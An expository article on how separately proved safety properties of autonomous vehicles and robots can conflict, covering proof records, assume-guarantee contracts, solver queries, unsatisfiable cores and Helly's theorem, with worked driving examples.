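# Checking that separately verified safety properties of an autonomous system do not conflict

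## What a safety property is, and how two of them can conflict

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a self-driving car, a drone or a factory robot, that chooses its own actions with little human intervention. Some of its mistakes can kill people, so engineers try to prove before deployment that particular bad events will never happen. They usually prove one requirement at a time. For example, they might prove that a car never hits the vehicle ahead and, in a separate project with different software, that it never leaves its lane. Even if both proofs are correct, the car can end up in a situation where every available action breaks one requirement or the other. Engineers have to check for such conflicts separately because neither proof covers the other requirement.

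### Properties, preconditions and controllers

A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens, such as "never touch another vehicle". *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, distinguishes safety from liveness, the requirement that something good eventually happens, such as reaching the destination. A car that stays in the garage satisfies nearly every safety property. Conflicts between safety properties therefore arise mostly when a vehicle is moving, or where standing still is dangerous, such as on a railway crossing.

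The controller is the program or neural network that turns the sensed state (such as a car's speed, its position and its distance from everything around it) into an action such as braking or steering. Most properties apply to the controller only in some states. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives the general form: for any input that meets one condition, called the precondition, the network produces an output that meets another. For a controller, the condition on the output is a set of permitted actions. One of the book's examples is a robot that can move left, right, forward or backward, and whose controller must not output "right" when there is an obstacle to the robot's right. The precondition is that there is an obstacle to the right, and the permitted actions are left, forward and backward.

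Engineers also specify the roads, speeds and weather in which the whole system is meant to work. These conditions are called its operational design domain. The designers of a car built for dry motorways do not need to prove that it is safe on icy village streets, or resolve conflicts that can only occur there, provided that the car stays off such streets.

### What a proof establishes

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a model of a system has a property for every input in a stated range, whereas testing tries a finite number of cases. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft as their test case. Its developers had explored replacing a lookup table of more than two gigabytes with 45 small neural networks. The networks take in the distance, angle and speed of an intruding aircraft and output one of five pieces of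 advice, from "no turn needed" to "turn hard right". Earlier certification work had run 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered that insufficient for the networks because the inputs vary continuously, which leaves infinitely many untested encounters between any two tested ones.

Their tool, also called Reluplex, is a satisfiability solver, a program that finds values meeting a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or proves that none exist. The user describes a violation of the property, and the solver searches for an input that produces one. Any input it finds is a counterexample, and if it proves that none exists, the property holds over the whole range. Katz and colleagues used it to prove that one network always advises a hard right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. The proof took a little under five and a half hours.

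Such a result is stronger than any number of tests, but as Wongpiromsarn and colleagues point out, the guarantee applies to the model and not to the actual machine. The two can differ even in their arithmetic. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) note in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, while a deployed network computes with rounded ones, so a counterexample extremely close to the boundary of a property may appear or vanish depending on the software that runs the network. A proof also establishes nothing outside its stated range.

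### Why engineers prove properties separately

Part of the reason is how industry builds cars and aircraft. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, describe how manufacturers in both sectors began buying entire subsystems from suppliers in the 1980s, which contributed to errors that surfaced only when the parts were put together. Even within one design, different teams handle function, timing, safety and fault tolerance, each with its own skills and tools. Similarly, Phan-Minh (2019), in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles*, found that engineers often wrote specifications for self-driving cars independently of one another, each for a particular scenario, and combined them "in a rather ad-hoc fashion".

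The tools reinforce the habit of checking one property at a time. In the competition that Ladner and colleagues run, each task consists of one property specification, one network and one time limit. Until 2026, the contest's standard language could not express a property that involves several applications of a network. Version 2.0, released that year, allows several networks in one specification.

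Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so in practice the worst cases become infeasible as networks grow. Each of their networks has 300 nodes that are either on or off, and a naive method would have to consider all 2^300 combinations. Reluplex avoids most of them, but one property still took about four and a half days of computing across 41 networks, and the solver timed out on four more. Comparing the outputs for any two neighbouring inputs in the range requires two copies of the network side by side, which Katz and colleagues managed only for small networks. Tools have improved a lot since then, and the winner of the 2026 competition supports image networks and transformers, the architecture behind language models. Ladner and colleagues nevertheless call neural network verification an open problem.

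So this work usually produces separate proofs. Researchers at a seminar in September 2025 listed how to combine them into one coherent argument about the whole system as one of the key problems, according to the report by Chechik, Kang and colleagues in *Specification Engineering*.

### Three kinds of conflict

A₁(s) is the set of actions that one property permits in state s, and A₂(s) is the set that another permits. A property permits every action in states where its precondition does not hold.

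Two properties conflict in a state s when no available action is in both sets, that is, when A₁(s) ∩ A₂(s) is empty. For example, one property may require a car to brake hard because a van has stopped ahead, while another forbids hard braking because a motorcycle is close behind. If the first requires a deceleration of at least 6 metres per second squared and the second allows at most 4, no brake setting satisfies both. Written traffic rules can conflict in the same way, as when a badly parked car blocks a lane bounded by a solid line.

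Comparing properties two at a time can miss this kind of conflict. Albarghouthi suggests one property per direction for the robot, each forbidding a move towards an obstacle. If the robot is in a cell with obstacles on all four sides, any two or three of these properties still allow a move, but all four together allow none. Each property is written correctly. A designer who notices this case in advance can add a fifth action, standing still.

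In a conflict over time, the car has not yet violated either property, but every course of action ends in a violation. Suppose a car must never touch another vehicle and never enter the cycle lane beside it. It is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, 12 metres behind a van that has just stopped. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs about 16 metres to stop, so it will hit the van if it stays in its lane and enter the cycle lane if it steers around the van. It can still keep either property, but not both. A second earlier, about 26 metres from the van, it could have kept both by braking. A check of only the car's present position would find no violation at 12 metres, so detecting this kind of conflict requires a check that includes the car's motion.

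The last kind of conflict occurs when properties require opposite actions in states so similar that the sensors or the controller cannot treat them differently. Suppose that when a traffic light turns amber, a car 35 metres or more from the line must brake, and a closer car must drive on without braking. Each distance has exactly one required action, so no single state contains a conflict. But a car whose distance sensor is accurate to half a metre cannot tell 35.2 metres from 34.8. Better sensors would not always help. If a neural network outputs the braking force directly, that force normally varies continuously with distance, so somewhere near 35 metres the network will brake a little, which satisfies neither requirement.

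### Conflicts, bugs and trade-offs

A crash or a failed proof is not by itself evidence that two properties conflict. Far more often, presumably, the controller is just wrong. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) trains a neural network to drive on a highway and then tries to prove that two cars will never collide. The proof failed. After 3.6 hours the tool had returned 14,917 regions of inputs that violate the specification, and simulations produced 538 crashes. The crash that the paper illustrates was due to a bug in the network, which did not brake even though braking would have prevented the collision.

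To tell the two apart, ask whether any controller at all, starting from the same state, could have kept every property that applied. If one could, the remedy is to repair or retrain the controller. If none could, retraining is wasted effort, and the designers have to change something else: a requirement, the hardware, the operational design domain, or the order in which properties give way. (Whether a conflict is also a moral dilemma is a further question. The robot in its cell harms nobody.)

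Sometimes a check fails because the property is wrong. Katz and colleagues tested 36 networks to see whether "no turn needed" is never the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is distant and slow. The property failed on 35 of them, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. Another failed property revealed a real discrepancy between a network and the lookup table it was meant to replace, and they planned to retrain that network.

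Faults that come from combining components are harder to classify. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe an autonomous vehicle with a planner that draws a path, a safety system that brakes hard when the vehicle strays from the path and gets too close to an obstacle, and a steering controller that protects the steering gear by limiting how fast the wheels turn at low speed. On a tight turn beside a concrete barrier, the steering limit makes the vehicle drift off its path towards the barrier. The safety system brakes, the lower speed tightens the steering limit further, and the vehicle can end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection. The analysis traced this to an unfortunate choice of parameters for the shape of the planned paths. If that is right, a planner with better parameters could have met every requirement, so by the test above the fault was a bug, even though it looks like a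 conflict between protecting the steering and avoiding the barrier. No team would have found it by checking only its own component.

A trade-off differs from a conflict because one side is a preference, which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Passengers prefer gentle braking, for example. If the vehicle has to make an emergency stop to avoid a pedestrian, they are less comfortable, but no safety property is violated. Some verification papers separate the two explicitly. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) has one set of specifications for safety and another for performance. But a trade-off becomes a conflict if engineers write the preference as a strict requirement, such as a rule that deceleration must never exceed 3 metres per second squared.

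*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives an example of a requirement that could be either a safety property or a preference. On a highway with a limit of 65 miles per hour, most people drive at 80. An autonomous car can obey the limit or match the traffic, and either choice may raise the risk of an accident. If matching the traffic is a safety property, it conflicts with the limit in a single state. If it is a preference, to be pursued only as far as the law allows, the car drives at 65 and there is no conflict, but the faster traffic is just as dangerous. Sorting requirements into properties and preferences is therefore a safety decision, and a team can easily make it without noticing.

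### Why consistency comes before proof

Albarghouthi and others in the field think that working out what to require of a system is harder than verifying it. *Open-world verification* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) includes this problem in a list of grand challenges from the Roadmap Working Group of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's technical committee on verifying autonomous systems. The group considers verification key to establishing justified confidence in autonomous systems, but finds that these systems strain existing practice. It says that both specifying and verifying the range of decisions a system may need to make are difficult, and asks for "coherent and consistent approaches" to writing such specifications.

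A controller can be proved to meet two requirements only if they are consistent. If they conflict in a state that the car can reach, no controller meets both there, so any attempt to prove both for one controller over a range that includes that state must fail. Separate proofs can still succeed if they concern different components or if one of them leaves that state out of its range. The conflict then stays hidden until the parts run together in one vehicle.

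Organizing requirements better does not remove all conflicts between them. Large aerospace manufacturers are moving from written requirements to structured models, and *Integrating Formal Methods into Model Based Systems Engineering to Mitigate Requirement Escapes* (2026) warns that even a well-structured model can carry conflicting requirements into development. For road vehicles, some conflicts will probably remain because the highway code was written for people who apply it with judgement. Heriot-Watt University's *Perfecting self-driving cars*, which describes work on verifying driving rules, says that a car will occasionally face directly conflicting rules and have to ignore one or more of them. It adds that programmers alone cannot decide how a car should handle such cases, and that lawyers, security experts, system engineers and policymakers will have to help.

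## Listing what each proof covers, and when separate proofs can conflict

Two separately proved properties cannot conflict in a state that both proofs cover if the proofs are about the same deterministic controller on the same model. Such a controller always chooses the same action c(s) in a given state s. The first proof establishes that c(s) is in A₁(s), the set of actions that the first property permits, in every state that the proof covers. The second proof establishes the same for A₂(s), the set that the second property permits. In a state that both proofs cover, c(s) is therefore in both sets, so A₁(s) ∩ A₂(s) contains at least one action.

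The argument works for any number of properties, and the teams do not have to compare them, as long as every team verifies the same controller. It also rules out conflicts over time if each proof covers everything the controller will do from a given state onwards. It rules out conflicts between similar states only if the model includes sensing error, because a real controller acts on a measured state that may differ from the true one.

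### How conflicts survive separate proofs

The argument does not apply when the proofs concern different parts of the vehicle. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes theorem proving for low-level control, program verification for software components and automatic synthesis for decision-making components. Each technique yields a proof about its own component. In the earlier example of a car between a stopped van and a motorcycle, one supplier might prove that its emergency-braking module always brakes hard enough for the van, and another that its cruise-control module never brakes too hard for the motorcycle. Both proofs would be correct, but the two modules control the same brakes, so the car may be unable to satisfy both properties.

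A conflict can also go undetected when each proof shows only that some safe action exists. For the car that is too close to a stopped van to brake in time, one proof can rely on steering into the cycle lane and the other on braking in a straight line. In *Differential Game Logic*, Platzer (2014) analyses two-player games that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion, and proves that from every state exactly one player has a winning strategy. If the players are the controller and its surroundings, either the controller can keep both properties whatever happens or the surroundings can force it to break at least one, and proving separately that each property can be kept does not establish which.

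Sometimes separate proofs rest on assumptions that cannot all be true at once. Suppose one team proves that a car always stops for pedestrians, assuming a speed of at most 13 metres per second (47 kilometres an hour), and another proves that it never leaves its lane, assuming a speed of at least 15 (54 kilometres an hour). Then only the pedestrian guarantee holds up to 13, only the lane guarantee holds from 15 upwards, and neither holds in between. A summary that marks both properties as "proved" would wrongly suggest that the car can have both guarantees at once. If the first team extended its proof to 20 metres per second, both guarantees would hold from 15 to 20, provided the two proofs also concerned the same controller and model.

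Finally, a proven property can hold vacuously because its precondition never occurs in the model. Suppose a car must pull over when an ambulance approaches from behind, but the traffic model contains no ambulances. Every controller satisfies the property in that model, including one that never pulls over. Any conflict with another property, such as a ban on crossing a solid line, then goes undetected until an ambulance approaches the car on a real road.

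Vacuous proofs are common enough to check for. Verification engineers at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem. This may not always be true elsewhere, as Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that in other studies the people doing the verification did not consider every vacuous pass a problem. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes a similar check for test runs. In its simplest form, the engineer replaces the required action with something impossible and evaluates the recorded run again. If the run still passes, the precondition never occurred in it.

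### A record for each proof

A list of properties marked "proved" does not show any of these cases. A more useful record gives, for each proof, the property, its precondition, the permitted actions, the model, the assumptions about the environment, the sensing error that the proof allows for, and the software version. The neural network in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* failed verification, but the paper also contains a successful proof, checked by the program KeYmaera X, about which accelerations are safe. The paper gives enough detail about this proof to fill in such a record.

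| Entry | Proof for a car driving behind another car |
|---|---|
| Property | The positions of the two cars stay at least one car length apart, however long the trip |
| Precondition | The car is behind the other one, and if both braked now (the car at its guaranteed minimum, the other at its maximum) they would stop more than a car length apart |
| Permitted actions | Braking at the guaranteed minimum or harder. Any other acceleration only if the car could keep it up until the next decision and still stop in time |
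| Model | Two points on a line, with no reversing, a top speed, and a limit on the time between the car's decisions |
| Environment assumptions | One straight lane and one other car, with a limit on how hard that car can brake |
| Sensing error | None: the controller receives exact positions and speeds |
| Software version | KeYmaera X 5.1.1, with version 1.0 of the proof files (March 2025) |

The proof covers a set of permitted actions, called a control envelope, and shows that any controller that stays within the envelope is safe in the model. Each controller therefore needs a second proof that it stays within the envelope. After the first network failed, the researchers trained another in harsher traffic, in which the other cars often braked without warning. The second network had no crashes in 1,000 simulated drives behind a braking car, so it would probably have been approved on testing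 alone. But the verification tool found 11,059 input regions in which the network left the envelope, and simulations started from those regions produced thousands of crashes.

The paper also has a proof for the case in which the other car is behind. The researchers could prove the two cases independently because the model contains only one other car. The fallback action is to brake if the other car is ahead and to accelerate if it is behind.

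On a real road, a car can have one car ahead of it and another behind. Suppose all three are driving at 30 metres per second with 10-metre gaps between them. The middle car makes a decision once a second, and every car can brake or accelerate at 5 metres per second squared, up to a top speed of 40 metres per second. The formula for the car ahead then permits only braking at more than about 3.2 metres per second squared, because that car may already be braking as hard as it can. The formula for the car behind permits only speeding up, because if that car accelerated to top speed and the middle car waited a second before doing the same, the 10-metre gap would be gone. No acceleration satisfies both formulas, even though both proofs are correct. A reader can spot the risk of conflict in the environment entries of the two records, each of which allows for only one other car.

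Combining the two envelopes in KeYmaera X might not expose the problem. In the tool's logic, a safety property holds if it is true after every run of the model, and a failed check ends a run. A controller that accepted only accelerations satisfying both formulas would have no action to choose in the state just described. No run would continue from there, so the safety property would hold vacuously. The designers would do better to drop the worst-case assumption about the driver behind, who would normally brake too. That would probably remove the conflict in this example, but the guarantee would then depend on how that driver behaves.

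The model entry matters partly because two models can use the same word for different actions. In the written specification for this case study, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator's default configuration, it lowers the target speed by 5 metres per second. If a car is driving at 10 metres per second with a target of 20, "brake" lowers the target to 15 and the car speeds up. Two proofs could therefore both permit "brake" without permitting any physical action in common.

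A single overall figure for sensing error is not enough. TaxiNet, a Boeing neural network, uses camera images to help guide aircraft along taxiways. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) reports that TaxiNet estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. A proof that relies on the 91.25% figure does not cover taxiing in poor light.

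### Comparing records by program

People can compare a few records by eye, but a whole vehicle has too many for that. Assume-guarantee contracts put the same information into a form that a program can compare. A contract is a pair (A, G), where A is what a component assumes about its surroundings and G is what it must guarantee when, and only when, A holds.

*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) gives an example in which a car must stop within three seconds when a traffic light is red. One contract guarantees that the brakes and the vehicle achieve this, assuming that the perception network reports "red". The other guarantees that the network reports "red" for every image close enough to a known picture of a red light. Together the contracts imply the requirement, so nobody has to analyse the whole car at once.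 But the second contract covers only the groups of images for which a solver has verified the network, so the paper proposes a monitor that detects any other image while the car is driving and triggers a fail-safe action.

Writing the assumptions by hand is difficult, so Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) compute them automatically in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. They first check that an aircraft's controller would be safe with perfect perception, then derive the least restrictive condition on the perception network's outputs that keeps the aircraft safe. This condition can also serve as a monitor during operation.

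*Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) presents a program of the same name that combines contracts. Its merging operation is for requirements that must hold simultaneously. The merged contract assumes both A₁ and A₂, and guarantees both G₁ and G₂ whenever those assumptions hold. In the example with the two speed ranges, the merged assumption is that the speed is at most 13 and at least 15, and a solver can show immediately that no speed satisfies it. Another operation, conjunction, is for requirements that need not hold together. It would produce the assumption that the speed is at most 13 or at least 15. An engineer who chose conjunction by mistake would get a contract that seems to cover almost every speed but never guarantees both properties at once.

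The middle car on the highway can have one car ahead and another behind, so the merged assumption is possible. The problem is in the guarantees, so a program also has to check that, in every state the merged assumption allows, some action meets both of them. Engineers can do this early. *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017) points out that the contracts alone are enough to assess whether suitable components exist, before anyone has fully implemented them.

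Contracts can also expose a mismatch between connected components. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) extends Pacti to requirements about sequences of events and tries it on an emergency-braking system, in which a supervisor sets the speed and the vehicle follows it. When the nearest obstacle is more than 15 metres away, the supervisor treats the road as clear and may command a speed, in metres per second, as low as a tenth of the distance in metres. The vehicle's contract assumes that any command to keep moving is for at least 2 metres per second. At 16 metres, the supervisor may command 1.6 metres per second, which breaks that assumption.

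In about a second, Pacti derived the condition missing from both contracts, which is that the obstacle must be at least 20 metres away whenever the road counts as clear. Since everything beyond 15 metres counts as clear, accepting this condition means assuming that no obstacle is ever between 15 and 20 metres away, which is unrealistic for a car that approaches obstacles gradually. Raising the supervisor's lowest command to 2 metres per second seems a better repair.

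A failed contract check does not prove that two requirements conflict. Narter and colleagues designed their procedures never to accept a false result, but this means the procedures sometimes return a stricter condition than necessary or fail to confirm a true result. Watson and colleagues also note that contracts cannot quantify how safe a system is when one of its components does not meet its contract.

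### What a change reopens

When developers retrain a controller, they have to repeat every proof about it, and the one-controller argument does not apply until they do. They do not have to repeat proofs about an envelope. In the highway case study, the reaction time and braking limits are symbols that can take any value within the stated constraints, so the envelope proof would still hold if the network and the brakes were both replaced. This saves work because people have to write such proofs largely by hand, although KeYmaera X checks this one in about 15 seconds. The developers would still have to check that the new network stays within the envelope. That check took about two to four hours for the networks that failed.

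After a controller is repaired, the same entries must be rechecked as after retraining, because a repair for one property can break another. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) tries to limit this by training on the failures together with safe examples of the original controller's behaviour. In one experiment, the researchers instead used a method that adds a patch to the network, but their verification tool did not support the resulting architecture, so the patched controller had no proof.

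Some updates can also be certified in advance. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) computes a range of values for a network's parameters within which a chosen property is certain to hold, and *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the idea to controllers that keep learning after deployment. To guarantee two properties this way, an update would have to stay within both ranges. The ranges overlap if the network's current parameters lie in both, but the overlap may be too small to allow any useful learning.

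If the surroundings change, the environment entry must be checked again, even if the software stays the same. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for cases where new obstacles appear after deployment and invalidate the original proof. The method first tries to repair the proof locally, and changes the controller only if that fails. It succeeded in every case on four benchmarks with five new obstacles, in tens of seconds on average, while retraining from scratch usually failed. But if the method changes the controller, the proofs of all its other properties must be checked again.

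Somebody also has to notice when the surroundings have changed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which verifies a widely discussed set of rules for self-driving cars, treats how to detect whether a safety proof applies while the car is driving as the question that remains after the proof. If the cameras or perception network are replaced, the sensing-error entry must also be checked again, along with every proof that relies on it.

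Adding a property does not invalidate the existing proofs, but the new property may conflict with the old ones. If the team can prove it for the same controller, on the same model and under the same assumptions, then by the one-controller argument the properties do not conflict in any state that all the proofs cover. Otherwise the team has to check the new property together with all the others whose preconditions can hold at the same time. Checking them in pairs is not enough, because properties that are compatible in pairs can still conflict as a group, as with the robot surrounded by obstacles.

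## Finding states in which no action satisfies every property

Unless every proof is about the same controller, somebody has to check the properties together. To find conflicts in a single state, an engineer searches for a state s in which each available action violates at least one property. If U(s) is the set of actions available in s, the query is

∃s ∀a ∈ U(s): a ∉ A₁(s) or a ∉ A₂(s) or … or a ∉ Aₙ(s)

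where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for all". Only the properties whose preconditions hold in s can rule anything out. It would be a mistake to search only for states in which all n preconditions hold at once. A car is never on a motorway and at a school crossing at the same time, so with a long list of properties that search would find nothing, and the list would wrongly look free of conflicts.

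### A parked car beside a solid line

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues take an example from two official Singapore driving handbooks. One advises leaving a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle, and the other prohibits crossing a solid double white line. An autonomous car behind a badly parked car may be unable to pass it without breaking one of these rules.

Suppose that the lane is 3.5 metres wide, the parked car takes up 1.2 metres of it, and the autonomous car is 1.9 metres wide. Let y be the distance in metres from the kerb side of the lane to the centre of the autonomous car. The car's sides are 0.95 metres from its centre, so the rules become:

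- Clearance: y − 0.95 ≥ 1.2 + 1.0, so y ≥ 3.15
- Solid line: y + 0.95 ≤ 3.5, so y ≤ 2.55

The lower limit on y exceeds the upper limit by 0.6 metres, so no position satisfies both. The car would fit through with 0.4 metres to spare, so the conflict comes from the required clearance, not the width of the road. More generally, if the parked car takes up p metres of the lane, the clearance rule is y ≥ p + 1.95, and the rules conflict whenever p is more than 0.6.

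So far we have assumed that the car must pass the parked car. If it can also stop behind it, it breaks neither rule, and a check of these two properties finds no conflict. But the parked car may be there all day. *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) includes not obstructing traffic among the rules that autonomous cars aim to follow. An engineer could write this rule as a third property, that the car must not stand still behind a parked vehicle when the road beyond is clear. With this property added, every action violates at least one of the three.

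Any two of the three properties are still compatible, because the car can stop, cross the line, or squeeze past within its lane, and each option breaks only one property. Comparing the properties in pairs would therefore miss the conflict, as with the robot surrounded by obstacles. Which option is best depends on how the designers rank the properties.

### Why "for all actions" makes the query harder

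When Katz and colleagues searched their aircraft networks for forbidden advice, they could check each candidate input with one calculation, because the network determines the advice. A search for conflicts has no controller to determine the action, so confirming a candidate state requires showing that every possible action violates at least one property. A car can choose among infinitely many steering angles and braking forces, so its actions cannot be checked one by one.

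Asking the solver for a state and an action together does not show whether a conflict exists. The solver will return something like driving gently along an empty road if the action has to satisfy every property, or driving into a wall if it has to violate one.

*Timed Orchestration for Component-based Systems* (2015) describes one remedy, which is to run two solvers in turn. The first looks for a state that might be a conflict, and the second looks for an action that every property permits in that state. In the parked-car example, let p range from 0 to 1.5 metres, and assume that the car has to pass. The first solver might try p = 0, and the second might find that y = 2.2 is permitted. That position is permitted whenever p is at most 0.25, so the first solver can discard all those states. It then tries p = 0.5, the second solver finds y = 2.5, and the first discards every state up to p =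 0.55. When the first solver tries p = 1.2, the second finds no permitted position, which proves that this state is a conflict. If parked cars never took up more than 0.5 metres, the search would have ended one step earlier, proving that no conflict exists.

The loop could also go on forever, discarding a thinner slice of states each time. In *An Instantiation-Based Approach for Solving Quantified Linear Arithmetic*, Reynolds, King and Kuncak (2015) let the second solver answer with a formula instead of a number. For example, y = p + 1.95 means "drive exactly one metre from the parked car". This formula covers every state up to p = 0.6. They prove that the loop always ends if the formulas are chosen suitably and the conditions are linear, meaning that the conditions only add variables and multiply them by constants.

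Many driving properties are nonlinear because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues (2024), in *Quantified Linear and Polynomial Arithmetic Satisfiability via Template-based Skolemization*, explain that solvers handle queries without "for all" very well, but that the standard way of eliminating "for all" takes doubly exponential time. Loops like the one above avoid that step but may return "unknown", which does not rule out a conflict.

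One method searches for a formula that gives a suitable action in every state, trying polynomials up to a chosen degree. If it finds one, the properties are compatible, and the formula could serve as a simple controller. If it finds none, a more complicated formula might still exist. In tests that required producing such formulas, the method solved considerably more problems than Z3 and CVC5, two leading solvers.

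The same kind of query can handle written rules with deadlines. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) uses such a query, with "for all" ranging over everything that could happen next.

### Cases where an ordinary query is enough

If there are only a few actions, the engineer can list them. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (2018) gives the example of a door that must be locked when nobody has authorized entry and unlocked when there is a fire signal. The solver only has to find a state in which one rule forbids "locked" and the other forbids "unlocked", and it returns the state with a fire signal and no authorization.

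If the action is a single number, such as the braking force, and each property sets a lower or upper limit on it, the properties conflict in any state where some lower limit is above some upper limit. The solver can search for such a state directly.

With several continuous controls, three properties can conflict even if any two of them are compatible. Let u₁ be a car's acceleration and u₂ its steering to the right, in suitable units, so that negative values mean braking and steering left. A motorcycle close behind rules out braking, so u₁ ≥ 0. A cyclist on the left rules out steering left, so u₂ ≥ 0. To avoid an obstacle ahead, the car has to brake, steer left or do some of both, so u₁ + u₂ ≤ −1. The car can satisfy any two of these properties. Without the cyclist it could steer left, without the motorcycle it could brake, and without the obstacle it could keep its speed and direction. But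 the first two properties together require u₁ + u₂ ≥ 0, which contradicts the third, so no action satisfies all three.

Adding the inequalities exposed the contradiction. Farkas' lemma guarantees that this works whenever linear constraints have no common solution, because some sum of them, each multiplied by a weight of zero or more, is an impossible statement such as 0 ≤ −1. The query then becomes whether there are a state and weights that give a contradiction, which contains no "for all". The constraints must be linear in the action but can be nonlinear in the state. *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (Liu, 2025) uses the lemma to check that a system with limited control inputs can stay safe while moving towards a target.

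Tan and Dimarogonas (2022), in *Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems*, divide the state space into small squares. At the centre of each square, they compute the largest margin by which a single action can meet all the constraints. If the margin is negative, the constraints conflict at that state. If it is positive, the same action also works in nearby states, because the constraints change at a limited rate. If those nearby states do not cover the whole square, they split it and check the smaller squares.

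In their example, two constraints keep a system's state between two ellipses. With control inputs of up to 3, the method proved in 169 seconds that the constraints were compatible. When the researchers reduced the limit to 2, the method took 23 seconds to find a state with no permitted action. The margin in that state was 0.5 with the limit at 3 and −0.36 with the limit at 2. The number of squares grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so the method suits only small models.

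### Naming the properties at fault

Once a search has found a conflict, the engineer needs to know which properties cause it. The first step is to fix the state and ask the solver for an action that satisfies all the properties. Since no such action exists, many solvers can return an unsatisfiable core, which is a subset of the conditions that cannot all be satisfied together. *Programming Z3* (Bjørner, 2025), a set of lectures by one of the Z3 solver's developers, shows how to label each condition so that the solver returns the core as a list of labels. If each label is the name of a property, the list gives the properties that cause the conflict.

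A core may also contain properties that have nothing to do with the conflict. In the parked-car example, it might include the clearance rule, the solid line, the duty to make progress and the speed limit. To shrink the core, the engineer or a program removes one property at a time and runs the solver again. The car still has no permitted action without the speed limit, so that property can be left out. Without the clearance rule, the car could pass within its lane, so that rule has to stay, as do the solid line and the duty to make progress. The result is a minimal core, meaning that removing any property from it would resolve the conflict, although a different core with fewer properties may exist.

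In *Minimal unsatisfiable core extraction for SMT*, Guthmann, Strichman and Trostanetski automated this procedure and tested it on 498 standard problems. On average, the minimal cores were 45% smaller than Z3's default cores, but took close to 30 seconds to compute, compared with about 2.5 seconds for the default cores. Z3 now has a setting that minimizes cores, but it is off by default.

A state can have several minimal cores. If a lorry is approaching in the other lane, crossing the line would also violate the rule against driving into the path of an oncoming vehicle. One core then consists of the clearance rule, the duty to make progress and the solid-line rule, and another has the oncoming-vehicle rule in place of the solid-line rule. An engineer who saw only the first core might allow the car to cross solid lines in emergencies, but the second core would still rule out every action in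 this state. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) gives a similar example and points out that the designer has to resolve every core.

Bjørner describes a way to list all the minimal cores. The program repeatedly picks a set of properties that neither contains a known core nor lies inside a set already known to be compatible. If the new set is compatible, the program adds properties until no more fit. Otherwise, it removes properties until a minimal core remains. Giving up the properties left out of an enlarged set is a possible repair, because the rest are compatible. The state with the lorry has three such repairs: giving up the clearance, the progress, or both the line and the oncoming vehicle's right of way. A complete search may be impractical for long lists of properties because, as *Tunable Online MUS/MSS Enumeration*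 (2016) notes, the number of cores can grow exponentially.

### How many properties to check together

A single query can in principle cover all the properties, but engineers often check smaller groups because the solver may run out of time or different teams may hold the properties in different formats. Twenty properties form more than a million groups of two or more. A theorem of geometry shows that engineers need to check far fewer groups if the actions permitted by each property form a convex set. A set is convex if it contains everything between any two of its actions, as the set of all decelerations from 2 to 6 metres per second squared does.

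By Helly's theorem, if a finite number of convex sets in d-dimensional space have no point in common, then some group of at most d + 1 of them has no point in common. Here each set contains the control values that one property permits, and d is the number of continuous controls. For braking alone, d is 1 and each set is a range of values. Checking pairs of properties is then enough, because if the ranges have no common value, the highest lower limit is above the lowest upper limit, and the two properties that set those limits conflict.

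For braking and steering together, d is 2 and the groups have to be triples, as the example with the motorcycle, the cyclist and the obstacle shows. To see why larger groups are unnecessary, take four convex sets in a plane, any three of which share a point. Let z₁ be a point in every set except perhaps the first, z₂ a point in every set except perhaps the second, and so on. If the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral, its diagonals cross. Suppose they run from z₁ to z₃ and from z₂ to z₄. Both ends of the first diagonal are in sets 2 and 4, so by convexity the whole diagonal is too. Likewise, the second diagonal is in sets 1 and 3, so the crossing point is in all four sets. If instead one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, or on its edge, that point is in all four. *How many settings can a tight Bell inequality require?* (2026), a paper on a different subject,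 includes a short proof for any number of sets and dimensions.

With three controls, even checking the properties three at a time can miss a conflict. The introductory text *Helly's Theorem* (2026) gives the equations x = 0, y = 0, z = 0 and x + y + z = 1. Any three of them have a common solution, but all four do not.

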